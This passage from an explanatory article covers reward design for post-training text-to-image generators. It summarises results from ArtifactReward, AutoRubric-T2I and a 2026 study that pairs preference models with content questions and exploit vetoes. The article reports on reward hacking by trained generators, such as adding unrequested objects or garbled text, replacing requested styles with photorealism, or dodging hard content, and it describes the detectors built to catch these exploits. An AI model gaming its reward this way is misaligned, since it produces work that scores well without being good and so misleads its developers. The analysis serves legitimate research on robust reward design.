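| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| Alignment model | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
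| Alignment model and ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. In the small model's HPS run, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute this fall to less exaggerated colour, and the other results support that explanation. With the object detector, which doesn't reward vivid colour, adding ArtifactReward raised the aesthetic rating. In the large model's HPS run, it also raised the overall WISE score from 0.451, which was below the original model's 0.469, to 0.488.

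A generator could probably exploit ArtifactReward by avoiding anything difficult to draw, for example by showing a plain wall instead of people, or hands in pockets instead of hands holding a racket. Hong and colleagues judged the trained generators with automatic benchmarks and example pictures, but reported no test for exploits of ArtifactReward itself. When they added ArtifactReward to HPS, consistency with the prompt rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.300 on the small model, so the generator was at least not simply leaving out what the prompt asked for.

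### Splitting one score into many checks

AutoRubric-T2I, from Kao and colleagues, replaces the single preference score with a list of written criteria. As Ban, Hsu and colleagues describe it in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the method fits a logistic regression to human choices between images, to select the useful criteria and decide how much each should count. In the usual form of such a regression, with s_k(x, c) as the image's score on criterion k, the reward is

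r(x, c) = Σ_k w_k · s_k(x, c).

The weights w_k are chosen to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to Σ|w_k|. This penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful criteria to exactly zero, which leaves a short list that a developer can read. The developer can then remove a criterion that rewards, say, attractive people. But the weights are still fitted to human choices, so they can reproduce the voters' biases. The reward model also doesn't penalize faults that no criterion covers.

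Ban and colleagues combine a preference model with written checks. Most of them work at Arena, a company whose website asks visitors to vote between pictures from two unnamed models. One version of the system uses PickScore, and the other uses a new preference model based on Qwen3.6-27B, which they trained on about 5 million Arena votes. While training it, they randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation, which should make the model less sensitive to such superficial differences.

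Even so, when they trained FLUX.2-dev, a 2025 generator, on either preference model alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They therefore added checks one at a time, each of which dealt with a problem that had appeared without it.

The first check is for missing content. Gemini breaks each training prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each picture. The reward is the share of positive answers. This led the generator to add things that made positive answers more likely. One prompt described children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

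A second set of questions therefore penalises unwanted additions. When Ban and colleagues applied these questions to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background details, leaving one scene on a plain white background. They now use the questions only for prompts that Gemini classifies as strict. With the Arena preference model, this restriction raised the win rate against the original generator from 60.5% to 64.2%.

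Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits. In one, the generator added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless lettering on a napkin. In the other, it replaced a requested style with cinematic photorealism. For example, a prompt for a picture in the style of the children's book illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph. The researchers built a detector for each exploit. The text detector examines one picture at a time. The style detector compares the picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, because excessive realism is hard to judge from a single picture.

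The detectors can cancel a reward but cannot grant one. Let z be a picture's preference score after standardisation, so that 0 is average, and let v be 1 if a detector has found an exploit and 0 otherwise. Training then uses

z − v · max(z, 0).

If a picture contains an exploit, the veto lowers a preference score of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Ban and colleagues also tried adding a reward for passing the detectors, which gave the generator another score to maximize. The generator trained this way won only 52.6% of comparisons with the original, against 63.5% for the one trained with the veto.

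The table shows the win rate (%) of each trained version of FLUX.2-dev against the original on 1,000 prompts, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each of the two columns is for a different preference model used as part of the reward.

| Reward | Arena model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and content questions | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| The same, with limits on additions for strict prompts | 64.2 | 58.1 |
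| The same, with exploit vetoes | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Average of the generators with and without vetoes | 66.0 | 62.6 |

Using content questions alone, with no preference model, gave a win rate of only 36.6%. A baseline that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and in some stages added rewards for GenEval or text rendering, had a lower win rate of 29.0%. Adding CLIP to HPS had helped the older FLUX.1-dev, so a sum of similarity and preference scores that improves one generator may well harm a stronger one.

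The vetoes did not raise the win rate by themselves. They seem to have changed which comparisons the generator won, since clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with vetoes and 3% without. Averaging the weights of the two generators worked better than using either one alone, perhaps because they mostly failed on different prompts. These figures don't measure how often garbled text or unwanted photorealism appeared after the repair.

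Votes by Arena's visitors support the overall result. The averaged generator had an Elo rating of 1202, against 1133 for the original FLUX.2-dev, each with a margin of about 13 points. That 69-point gap corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A second generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1204 to 1224 when trained with the content questions, the limits on additions, and a reward for legible text. Without that last reward, training had made text less legible. Votes from real users on live prompts are much stronger evidence than another automatic score. But the Arena preference model learned from the same site's votes, so the higher ratings could partly reflect tastes particular to its visitors.

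This design still has weaknesses. A veto only brings an exploit back to average, so a picture with garbled text can still earn a good total from its content score. Qwen3.6-27B answers all the questions and runs both detectors, and the Arena preference model is a version of the same network, so an error in how it processes images could affect every part of the reward at once. Using PickScore as the preference model reduces that risk. Most importantly, Ban and colleagues had to find each exploit in a trained generator's pictures before they could write a detector for it, so a new exploit would go unpunished until somebody noticed it.
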